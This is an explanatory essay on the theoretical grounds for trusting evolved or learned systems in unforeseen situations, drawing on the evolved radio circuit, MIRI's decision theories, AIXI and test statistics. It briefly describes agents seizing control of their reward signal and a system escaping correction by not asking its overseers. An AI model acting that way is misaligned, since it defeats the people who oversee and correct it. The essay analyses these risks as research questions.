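# Theoretical grounds for expecting an evolved or learned system to decide well in unanticipated situations

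## The question and the evolved circuit that prompted it

Natural selection and machine learning both produce working systems without anyone designing the parts. Many variants arise, and those that score better become the starting point for the next round. The resulting system has worked in the conditions where it was selected and in any further tests people ran on it. Eventually it will meet other conditions, including some that nobody thought to list. Decision theorists, learning theorists and engineers give quite different answers about what would justify expecting it to decide well in them.

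Soares and Fallenstein (2014) state the question unusually precisely in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of artificial systems smarter than people. They argue that good test results do not justify high confidence in such a system, because it may meet situations its programmers have neither experienced nor imagined. High confidence, they say, also requires a theory of why "that algorithm, specifically" should choose well in situations nobody foresaw. Their approach starts from a formal definition of the best decision. Their evidence that tests are insufficient is a single example, a circuit that evolved on a laboratory bench in England.

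### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. A conventional oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted to know whether a search could find an oscillator without capacitors. He had built a board with a grid of electronic switches that a PC could open and close to connect plugged-in components in any combination. For this experiment the components were ten transistors, and the target frequency was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles a second.

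A genetic algorithm did the searching. It holds a population of candidate wirings, each coded as a string. It sets up each one on the board, measures it, ranks the results, and makes the next generation by cutting and splicing the better strings, while keeping the best unchanged. Every score came from the physical circuit. After a pause of 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle, the PC took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, which is time for about 50 cycles at the target frequency. If *a* is the average amplitude of those readings and *f* their average frequency, the score, or fitness, was:

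fitness = *a* + *k* × (lowest *f* ÷ highest *f*) × (25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|)

Here *k* is a constant of the measuring device. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target. A circuit at 60 Hz or below earned only *a*, because British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz and Layzell did not want to reward a circuit for picking that up. He included the *a* at the front to give credit for any output, even noise, because transistors wired at random almost never oscillate and preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation failed to get started.

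Out of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope they showed a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with an unstable frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The signals seem to have stayed steady over 2 milliseconds, which was long enough to earn a good score. The board's printed track acted as the aerial and was connected to an open switch with an enormous electrical resistance. Many of the non-oscillating circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when a person's hand was close and stayed up until the hand moved away.

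Retellings have simplified the experiment. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) and Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems reaching unexpected solutions, both describe a single circuit, whereas Bird and Layzell wrote of "some". Soares and Fallenstein add that the same algorithm would have evolved an oscillator on a simulated board, but Bird and Layzell report no such run. They did simulate the successful oscillators, with all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, and the simulated copies did not oscillate. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), the research agenda that accompanied the decision theory paper, claims more cautiously that a search on a virtual board with only the features that seemed relevant would not have found *this* solution. This must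 be right, since a circuit in a simulation without radio waves has nothing to receive.

The ten circuits that truly oscillated are stronger evidence about the limits of testing than the better-known radio. The radio passed a very short test with a loose score, and a look at its output on an oscilloscope exposed it, so the obvious remedy is a better test. The ten oscillators did what Layzell wanted but were still fragile in ways the scoring had not measured. When the experimenters swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some oscillators ran well until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench, and then stopped, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering of the mains. When one of these circuits was set up again on the board, it worked with the iron on or off, but only if the PC set the switches in the original order.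 Bird and Layzell suspected that it needed some initial charge that only that order produced. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope on the bench as their path to ground, and they failed when Layzell disconnected it.

Other evolved hardware has similar weaknesses. *Evolution in Materio* describes a 1998 oscillator by Huelsbergen and colleagues whose frequency changed slightly on a different chip. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that Adrian Thompson's tone discriminator worked only at the temperature of his lab. Bird and Layzell explain that an evolutionary search may exploit any physical property that affects the score, and that a circuit isn't penalized for depending on a property that is present throughout the search.

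The figure of 10 in 20 is the search's success rate, so anyone who ran the search again might expect an oscillator about half the time. It can't be used to predict whether a particular circuit will keep working with a new transistor. Soares and Fallenstein's "specifically" matters because confidence in a method of producing systems, even when well earned, is different from confidence in one of its products.

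### Policies, regret and shifts

An example from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate most of the vocabulary for this subject. A maintenance robot must deal with a faulty machine, either by repairing it or by finding an engineer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repair works 60% of the time and a search for an engineer succeeds 90% of the time.

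A *policy* is the rule, however implemented, that maps what a system observes to what it does. "When the fault light comes on, fetch an engineer" is a policy. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, fetching an engineer has an expected utility of 0.9 and attempting the repair has 0.6. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does than the best policy available for the same task. A robot that always attempts the repair has a regret of 0.3, and one that always fetches an engineer has none.

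A *shift* is a difference between the situations a system was selected or tested in and those it later meets. Suppose the engineers move to another building, and the chance of finding one falls to 20%. The robot that always fetches has not changed, but it now has a regret of 0.4, because its perfect record also depended on the building.

An *intervention* sets some part of a situation to a value from outside, overriding what normally determines it. The hour normally determines whether the engineers' door is locked, so a guard who locks it at noon intervenes. In the notation of causal modelling, this is do(door = locked). Interventions can mislead a system that learns from patterns. A locked door usually means that the engineers have gone home, so a robot that has learned this pattern will turn back at noon even though they are still inside.

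A *world model* is information in a system from which one could predict the effects of actions on the system's surroundings. Richens and colleagues define it more precisely as an estimate, for every state and every action, of the probability of each possible next state, with an error below a fixed limit. The robot has part of a world model if its workings contain the information that turning left at the stairs leads to the engineers' office nine times in ten. A system can contain such information even if nobody put it there and no single component looks like a map.

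These terms help separate two predictions that people tend to confuse, one about what a system will do and one about whether what it does will be good. An engineer who understood the evolved radio could predict that it would fail when the PCs were turned off, because its signal would vanish. A beginner playing a strong chess program cannot predict its next move but has every reason to expect a good one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study the first kind of prediction. They ask which decisions an observer can rule out in a new environment, given the system's behaviour in an old one and the assumption that it picks whatever its internal model rates best. Ruling out a decision makes the system safer to use only if that decision would have been bad, and judging that requires a definition of "bad".

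### Three kinds of new situation

New situations vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is a *fresh draw* from the same source. For example, Layzell could have sampled one of his oscillators for another 2 milliseconds, on the same board, with the same equipment running around it. The reading would be new only in the sense that the next toss of a coin is new, and we can use ordinary statistics to work out how well past readings predict the next one.

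A *change of a listed kind* alters something that people named beforehand, perhaps to a value they never tried. The list can include descriptions such as "any transistor with this part number" or "any temperature between 10 and 30 degrees", which cover more cases than anyone could test. Richens and Everitt (2024) study changes like these in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They take a fixed set of variables that describe the environment and ask what a system must have learned if its regret stays low under interventions on them. They also note that some changes fit this scheme badly, such as a change in the set of variables itself or a bias in how cases are selected. Their main theorems also exclude changes of objective.

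The soldering iron was a *change nobody listed*. Layzell had listed one outside signal, mains hum, and used a 60 Hz cut-off to keep it from being rewarded. He had not listed radio signals from the PCs, and those were rewarded. Bird and Layzell give a general reason to expect this. In a simulation, the experimenter has to specify in advance every way the surroundings can affect the device. Hardware requires no such list, and the search determines which of countless physical influences the circuit responds to. Selection can therefore make a circuit depend on something nobody wrote down, and the list of things to test will then omit the one that matters.

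Whether a change is listed or unlisted depends partly on what people know. Once someone has seen an oscillator stop when a nearby soldering iron was switched off, they can add disturbances from the next bench to the test plan. Such a change is then listed, even though the circuit is the same.

### What any justification must contain

Anyone who claims that a particular system will decide well in new situations owes three things, whatever their theory.

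An argument that a system will decide well needs a *standard*, meaning a definition of a good decision. Layzell's fitness formula was a standard, and the radio circuits did well by it, but it did not capture what he had in mind.

A theoretical case for expecting good decisions also needs an assumption about the situations. For any policy and any observation it responds to, there can generally be a situation that produces the same observation but makes the policy's response the worst one available. A robot that always fetches an engineer when it sees a fault light does badly if the engineers have left, and one that always attempts the repair does badly if the spare part is missing. The fault light looks the same in both situations. Without some restriction on which situations can occur, no policy keeps its regret low in all of them, so no theory can guarantee good decisions unconditionally.

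An assumption can cover situations that nobody listed if it describes them by a property they share. The weight limit on a bridge, for example, covers lorries that nobody had built when the engineers set it. An answer to the original question has to rely on an assumption of this kind. The difficulty is finding a property broad enough to include the soldering iron, and having grounds for believing that it holds.

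Finally, they must connect *this* system to the standard and the assumption. This step is easy to miss, as one theorem shows. Richens and Everitt prove that a nearly correct causal model of an environment, meaning a world model that also gives the effects of interventions, is enough to work out policies whose regret under interventions grows only in proportion to the model's errors, as long as those errors are small. This is a *guarantee*, a proved statement that performance stays above some level whenever stated assumptions hold. Here the standard is regret, and the assumption is that changes are interventions on a fixed set of variables. But we can't apply the theorem to a given robot until someone shows that the robot contains such a model and acts on it. Nobody could have made that connection for the evolved oscillators by explaining their circuits, because Bird and Layzell found it hard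 to work out how the circuits kept time at all.

In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein ask for only two things, an understanding of precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and of why this practical system should solve it. They count the situations the system may face as part of the problem. It seems better to count them separately, since people can agree about what a good decision is and still disagree about which situations may arise.

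Versions of the argument are older than the 2014 papers. In 2004 Jason Lohn, who led a group at NASA that evolved antennas, described to Salon two schools among electrical engineers. One was happy with a black box as long as it worked, while the other needed to understand what was inside. Lohn said his group could not really help the second school. There are now at least five positions. Soares and Fallenstein hold that a formal standard of good decisions must come first, because people who cannot define the best decision are poorly placed to build something that approximates it. Those who share the black-box view hold that testing, monitoring and correction are enough, provided that people catch failures early and repair them. Others rely on theorems about the learning process, which limit how badly the resulting systems can do under stated conditions. A fourth position is that success on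 varied enough tasks forces a system to contain a world model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to systems that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Finally, some hold that only an account of how a particular system's own parts produce its behaviour will reveal what it depends on, including unexpected things such as soldering irons.

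## The view that a formal standard of good decisions must come first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made the fullest case for starting with a definition. In its 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein ask for an exact statement of the problem and an account of why a particular system will solve it. Little can be done on the account until the system exists, but work on the statement can start at any time, because what counts as deciding well doesn't depend on which machine later attempts it. They concede that application has often come before theory, but claim that certain pieces of theory have to come first where mistakes can put lives at risk.

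### The chess analogy

Proponents of this view take computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about Maelzel's Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that appeared to play chess by clockwork. He compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine and argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the last. No particular chess move follows from the position, he argued, and even if one player's move did, the opponent's reply would not. He concluded that no mere mechanism could play chess.

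Poe was right that the Turk had a man inside it, but wrong to think that the opponent's freedom to choose moves put chess beyond a machine. In 1950 Claude Shannon described what an ideal player would do. The player would build a tree from the current position, with a branch for every legal move and every reply, to the end of every possible game. The opponent's freedom only adds branches to this tree. The player would then mark each finished game as a win, a draw or a loss, and work backwards. A position where the player is to move is worth as much as the best position that move can reach, and one where the opponent is to move is worth as much as the worst.

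No computer can build the whole tree of possible chess games. But a programmer whose program looks a few moves ahead and then guesses still knows what the program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be very hard to justify confidence in a chess program without knowing that.

The chess analogy makes the project look a little more promising than it is. The rules of chess determine in advance every position that can arise, so a definition of the best move also covers positions nobody has foreseen, but nobody has such rules for the real world.

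### Two standard theories and how each goes wrong

An obvious definition of the best decision is the available action that would have the highest expected utility if the system took it. In their decision theory paper, Soares and Fallenstein argue that the problem with this definition is the "if". A deterministic program in a deterministic world does exactly one thing. Evaluating the alternatives requires describing a world in which the program does something it does not in fact do, and there is more than one way to describe that world.

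In *evidential decision theory*, the value of an action is the expected utility given the information that the agent took it. *Causal decision theory* instead treats the action as an intervention that changes only what it causes.

Evidential blackmail poses a problem for the first theory. An artificial agent that trades shares sees a 0.4% chance that a scandal will force out the chief executive of a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a message. She finds out whether there is a scandal, then writes to the agent, explaining all this and asking for $100 million, in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

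An evidential reasoner who receives the message pays. It reasons that, given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent whose policy is to pay will get the message whenever there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million 99.6% of the time and $150 million the other 0.4%, an average of $100.2 million. An agent whose policy is to refuse loses money only when there is a scandal, an average of $0.6 million. The evidential reasoner's regret is the difference, $99.6 million. A causal reasoner refuses because it sees that paying can't affect whether there is a scandal.

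The causal reasoner does badly in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The causal reasoner assigns its copy the same probability *p* of cooperating whatever it does itself. Its expected payoff is then 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects. The copy does too, and each gets 1. An evidential reasoner takes its own cooperation as proof that the copy cooperates too, so it cooperates and gets 2.

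Many decision theorists think that defection is still rational, because it gives a better result whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein object that two identical programs can't act differently, so the causal reasoner is considering outcomes that cannot occur. Cooperation is better on average even against an opponent that takes the same action only 90% of the time, yielding 1.8 compared with 1.2 for defection.

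### What updateless decision theory changes

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* in 2009. It makes two changes, and a second kind of blackmail shows why both matter. A researcher who can predict what the agent will do builds a computer virus. If she releases it, it will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay. A causal reasoner would pay once the virus was out, since $100 million is less than $150 million, so she releases it.

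Dai's first change is to choose a whole policy before taking the observation into account. The policy "refuse if the virus appears" means that the virus never appears, so an updateless agent refuses even if it sees one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a less strange example, in which keeping a secret requires hiding the harmless answer too. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that it is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents.

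The second change is to treat the choice as the output of an algorithm, and to suppose that the output is different everywhere the algorithm runs. If both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma run the same algorithm, they then either both cooperate or both defect. This kind of supposition is called a *logical counterfactual*.

Even a clever causal reasoner can make only some of these repairs itself. If it knows that someone is about to copy it, it will rewrite itself to cooperate, because that causes the copy to cooperate too. Once the copy has been made, it won't, because changing itself no longer affects the copy. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a blackmailer who already has the agent's original source code. A causal reasoner treats her prediction from that code as independent of anything it does now, so it declines to make itself blackmail-proof. In some versions of the problem,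 it would pay up to $49 million to avoid the improvement. So letting the system choose its own decision theory isn't safe by default.

### Where the formalisation breaks down

Nobody has turned this into satisfactory mathematics. One attempt adds logical links to causal diagrams, so that one node stands for the output of the agent's algorithm. But someone has to draw the diagram, starting from a world that, in enough detail, is described in terms of molecules. There is no general way to find every place where those molecules run a given algorithm, especially if one copy is written in another programming language. An opponent who mirrors the agent only 80% of the time is even harder to represent.

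The other attempt is a procedure that searches for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy with a proof that, if the program being assessed outputs this policy, the outcome follows. It returns the first such policy it finds. This would take more computation than any machine could do, which is acceptable in a definition. The more serious problem is that in logic a false statement implies everything. Suppose the program being assessed always outputs "low". One can prove that it never outputs "medium", and therefore that if it does, the best outcome follows. The procedure may then name "medium" as the best policy when "high" is better. Soares and Fallenstein report that this can't happen when the procedure assesses itself, but that gives little assurance when it assesses a trained or evolved system, which is a different program.

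An agent that decides by searching for proofs can also be led by its own search to the worse option. In the five-and-ten problem of Demski and Garrabrant, an agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it proved the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". It would then take the $5, which would make the sentence true, because in logic an if-then statement is true when its condition is false, and the agent never takes the $10. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that when one can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true", one can prove the sentence itself. A proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

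Adding some randomness to the agent's behaviour doesn't reliably help. Suppose an agent would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will conclude that going right is a terrible idea because doing so would imply that its circuits were damaged, regardless of what lies to the right.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, presented a successor to Dai's theory. They avoided the gap by assuming that someone supplies the diagram with the logical links already in it. They write that working out those links from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

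### Philosophers' objections

Some philosophers think the recommended choices are wrong. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of the paper and did not recommend it for publication, explains why in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a blackmailer will keep a ruinous secret for a single payment of $1, and nothing similar will ever happen again. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because blackmailers tend to leave people who would refuse alone. Schwarz calls this insane, since the blackmail has already happened and can no longer be avoided. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

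In his stranger example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory favoured childlessness, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist. So he has children and is miserable. A causal reasoner in his position would be better off, because he would have no children.

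Yudkowsky and Soares answer an older form of the complaint, which concerns Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take both the box and $1,000 in plain view. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the box if she expected the agent to take only the box. Causal reasoners take both and usually end up with $1,000. Their defenders claim that the problem merely rewards irrationality, as would a problem that paid agents who chose an option because it came first alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what agents choose, not to how they reach that choice, and that anyone can choose one box.

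Much of the dispute is about what to compare. Among people who already face a blackmailer, those who pay do better, but those who refuse may do better over a lifetime because they meet fewer blackmailers. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent could reasonably care about the lifetime total, but points out that which agent does best then depends on the environment, since someone might, for instance, set out to punish functional decision theorists. Schwarz would build a causal reasoner that cares what happens to others. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma above added the other's points to its own, cooperating would score one point more than defecting, whatever the other did.

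The engineer's comparison seems right for anyone deciding whether to trust a system in situations that haven't happened yet. This makes the $1 case much less convincing. But it also means that Schwarz is right about the environment, and that no one can complete the standard without saying something about which situations the system will meet.

### AIXI and the choice of prior

Marcus Hutter's *AIXI* is a bold answer to that question. It is an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The related *Legg-Hutter measure* scores any policy π by its average performance across them all:

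score(π) = Σ *w*(ν) × *V*(ν, π)

The sum runs over all computable environments ν. *V*(ν, π) is the policy's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, with earlier rewards usually counting for more. The weight *w*(ν) is roughly 2 to the power of minus the length of the shortest program for ν. These weights are the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it starts with. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest score.

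Soares and Fallenstein cite this measure as the kind of formalisation they want. It covers situations nobody listed, as long as a program could produce them. Their main objection is that it counts only the rewards an agent observes, so the highest-scoring agents would probably be those that seize control of the reward signal.

A worse problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs it. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can matter enormously for an agent that acts.

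Their construction starts from any policy that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing". They describe an environment that behaves just like the original weighted mixture while the agent keeps to the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure, an outcome they call hell. They then choose a language in which this environment has a program so short that it outweighs the original mixture by 1 to ε, for any ε they like, however small. While the agent keeps to the policy, both alternatives predict the same observations, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. The expected reward from departing is at most ε ÷ (1 + ε) of the maximum, which is less than ε. The agent will therefore keep to the policy as long as it expects more than ε of the maximum reward from doing so, which is 1% if ε is 0.01.

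With such a prior, AIXI might predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. It can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original Legg-Hutter measure. Under another prior, "do nothing" scores almost the maximum. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that *every* policy has this property, because for each one there is an environment that gives high reward for following it and low reward for departing from it.

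Leike and Hutter agree that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the chosen language to translate briefly into some reference language leaves open which reference language to use. A contrived language can also have a short translation. With ε at 0.01, running the original language on the dogmatic one takes only seven extra bits. Making the agent explore more would stop it from getting stuck, but the known method requires it to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

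Even a standard that covers every computable world can leave open which policies are good until someone assigns a probability to each world. These probabilities are an assumption about the situations the system will meet, and they cannot be derived from the theorems.

### Agents inside their world

AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a boy called Alexei playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and never has to think about himself. Real systems are *embedded agents*. They have no clean boundary that inputs and outputs cross, are smaller than their surroundings, can reason about and alter themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The evolved oscillators that depended on neighbouring equipment fit this description rather well.

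An agent's size relative to its world matters because the known optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. An agent smaller than its world can't hold a full description of that world, let alone of all the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this is also a problem for updateless decision theory, which MIRI favoured as a step towards confidence in unanticipated situations. In its present form, the theory has the agent choose a policy in advance. This makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations, but a realistic agent has to be able to think of new ones.

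### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a more modest standard. Their complaint about perfect rationality is that working out the best action takes time, and meanwhile the world moves on. A chess program that searched Shannon's tree to the end would choose the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They therefore rank programs instead of actions. Take a machine *M*, a set of environments with a probability *p*(*E*) for each, and a utility function. A *bounded-optimal* program is whichever program *l* that runs on *M* has the highest value of:

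Σ *p*(*E*) × *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Here *V* is the utility of what happens when machine *M* runs program *l* in environment *E*. For tournament chess on a PC with 8 megabytes of memory, at least one possible program must have the best expected results. By definition, any such program fits the machine and takes account of the chess clock.

Their main illustration is a mail sorter that has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, and when it does, the sorter uses the best answer it has. Running the procedures in order of speed gives an expected value of 0.25. Running only the most accurate one gives 0.21, because seven times in ten the next letter arrives before that procedure finishes.

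This standard has two advantages. Some program always meets it, and it applies to any program, however the program came about. But the designer has to supply the utility function and the probabilities of the environments, and the standard covers only the environments the designer includes. If the only one is a laboratory with the soldering iron plugged in, an oscillator that needs the iron could count as bounded-optimal.

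### Would finished theory help?

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, one of MIRI's funders, doubted that MIRI's theory would help much. He estimated that if the theory reached maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build systems that serve human interests. His estimate was about 10% when he allowed for other research.

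Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfactory, and that people should worry about an advanced system if they had no description of its workings that justified confidence. He doubted that a complete axiomatic account would be that description. He had found no case in which such an account had helped anyone predict or fix an AI system's problems, although AIXI had been available for years. Approximations practical enough to run might lose the properties that made the theory attractive, and few AI researchers had taken up the work. He thought it better to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when a situation is unfamiliar. Such a system would not need a perfect account of human wishes, since even a vague one would be enough to rule out killing the user.

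Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test case, because it combined ideas that the field already used. He pointed instead to Shannon, Turing, Bayes and the causal theorist Judea Pearl, whose basic theory practitioners rely on. He expected designers without comparable theory to guess at key decisions, and small early mistakes can last. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and the choice was still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares thought a flawed system was more likely to fail to work, or to be visibly unsafe in a way its builders didn't know how to fix, than to cause a catastrophe.

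Dewey's point about precedent still seems stronger. Soares's examples show that basic theory can be very useful, but Bayes and Pearl provide tools for particular kinds of reasoning, not a complete definition of the best decision. Even so, Dewey thought 10% was enough to justify funding some of the work.

### What became of the programme

The theoretical work later continued at Google. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues including Hutter (2025), develops a version of AIXI that is part of the world it models. It extends work on *reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. They let agents predict one another without an endless regress of "I predict that you predict". In this version of AIXI, each hypothesis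 describes a whole universe that includes the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe.

Such an agent can cooperate with its copy without any logical counterfactuals. It isn't certain which program it is, so it can treat each action as evidence about the universe it lives in, and universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of evidential decision theory. They defend it by arguing that an embedded agent's choice is part of the universe's development, not an intervention from outside. Evidential blackmail still appears to be a problem for it.

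Bad priors are also a problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to settle on the best response to its own beliefs, even when the true universe is among its hypotheses. The problem may be worse for an agent that is part of the universe it models, because it can treat its own departure from routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

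They also describe how this theory differs from the systems people build. The ideal agent updates exact probabilities over one unbroken life, while developers train real models by making small numerical adjustments on huge batches of data. They write that it is an open problem whether such training can reliably approximate the ideal, which is a version of part (2) of MIRI's requirement. Researchers can now work on this problem with capable systems, but the agent the theory describes is still not one of them.

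### Whether a standard is necessary

Any claim that a system decides well needs some standard, but it is much less clear that it needs a complete definition of the best decision. A factory manager can tell that a robot did badly if it left the machine broken, even without a view on how to act in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dewey's rough limits are also standards, and people could agree on many of them long before decision theorists agree on a complete definition.

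The best argument for going further is that ordinary tests can't distinguish the rival theories. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, evidential, causal and functional reasoners make the same choice when an action causes everything correlated with it. Three share-trading systems could therefore pass the same tests for years, then disagree about whether to send $100 million to a researcher who messages them. Testers who had never studied the theories would have no reason to include such a message. These disagreements matter more for software than for people, since others can copy a program exactly or read its code to predict it.

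Even a perfect definition would leave part (2) undone. Shannon's tree defines the best move in every position, but that is no evidence that a given program will find it. Layzell knew what an oscillator was, but he could not have predicted from any definition which of his circuits would stop when someone unplugged the soldering iron.

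## The view that testing, monitoring and correction are enough

Lohn's first school of engineers held that confidence in a machine comes from testing it, monitoring it and correcting its faults. On this view, a theory of why the machine decides well would be welcome but not necessary. For example, nobody needed a theory to discover that some of Layzell's oscillators depended on a soldering iron.

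### The case for building first

Practice often comes before theory, as MIRI's researchers accept. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and engineers had built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits their efficiency.

Correction also has an advantage over theory in dealing with unexpected problems, because a theory has to cover a problem before it arises, while a repairer only has to recognise it afterwards. Nobody had anticipated the soldering iron, but anyone could see that the oscillator had stopped. This is probably the best argument for the view, but it replaces the claim that a particular system will decide well in new situations with the claim that the system and the people watching it will together do acceptably over time.

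In AI, the closest position is what Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, called "prosaic" alignment. Alignment means getting a system to act as people intend. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* explains that this research assumes people will reach human-level general AI by scaling up existing techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Researchers who assume this can test their proposals on existing systems. "Prosaic" describes only the techniques, which Christiano thinks could eventually produce extremely capable systems.

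Dewey's argument that a system trained on human judgement needs only a vague idea of human wishes comes from Christiano, who compares good-enough behaviour to a huge crater with the right behaviour at its centre. A system that lands anywhere in the crater will ask people what they want and not manipulate them, and their answers then move it towards the centre. The argument is attractive, but it requires the system to keep asking in situations where nobody has tested it. A system that is wrong about when to ask is much harder to correct than one that is wrong about what people want for dinner, because it may not ask.

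Makers of driverless cars have turned testing and correction into a formal procedure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has approval guidelines that each new software release must meet. It also writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It describes the system, the methods and measures used to check it, and the results. Crash data from the road later provide a check on the argument. Waymo expects that if the data repeatedly agree with the argument, it can be confident that the same process will give similar results in new areas.

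A safety case is at least about a particular system, which is what Soares and Fallenstein ask for. The confidence it justifies depends on what its tests can establish.

### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can't conclude that *p* is zero, but can rule out any value so high that a clean run would have been a fluke. If a fluke means a chance below 1 in 20, the highest remaining value of *p* satisfies:

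(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails fewer than 3 times in 10,000. That may be fine for a machine in one workshop, but if people use the system 10 million times, the same clean record is compatible with about 3,000 failures. To lower that limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the tester would need 30 million clean tests.

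The 95% means that a system with a failure rate right at the limit would have failed at least once in 95% of such test runs. It is not the probability that this system's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on how common bad systems were to begin with. Layzell's search, for example, produced a real oscillator only half the time.

The calculation also assumes that the tests come from the same mixture of situations as the uses. Suppose that a fraction *q* of uses happen in some situation the tests left out, and that the system always fails there. Its overall failure rate is then:

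(1 − *q*) × *p* + *q*

More tests lower the limit on *p* but do not change *q*. Someone could have tested one of the fragile oscillators 10,000 times with the soldering iron plugged in and correctly concluded that it failed less than 3 times in 10,000 on that bench. If the iron was off for 1% of later uses, the true failure rate would be at least 1%, more than 30 times that limit.

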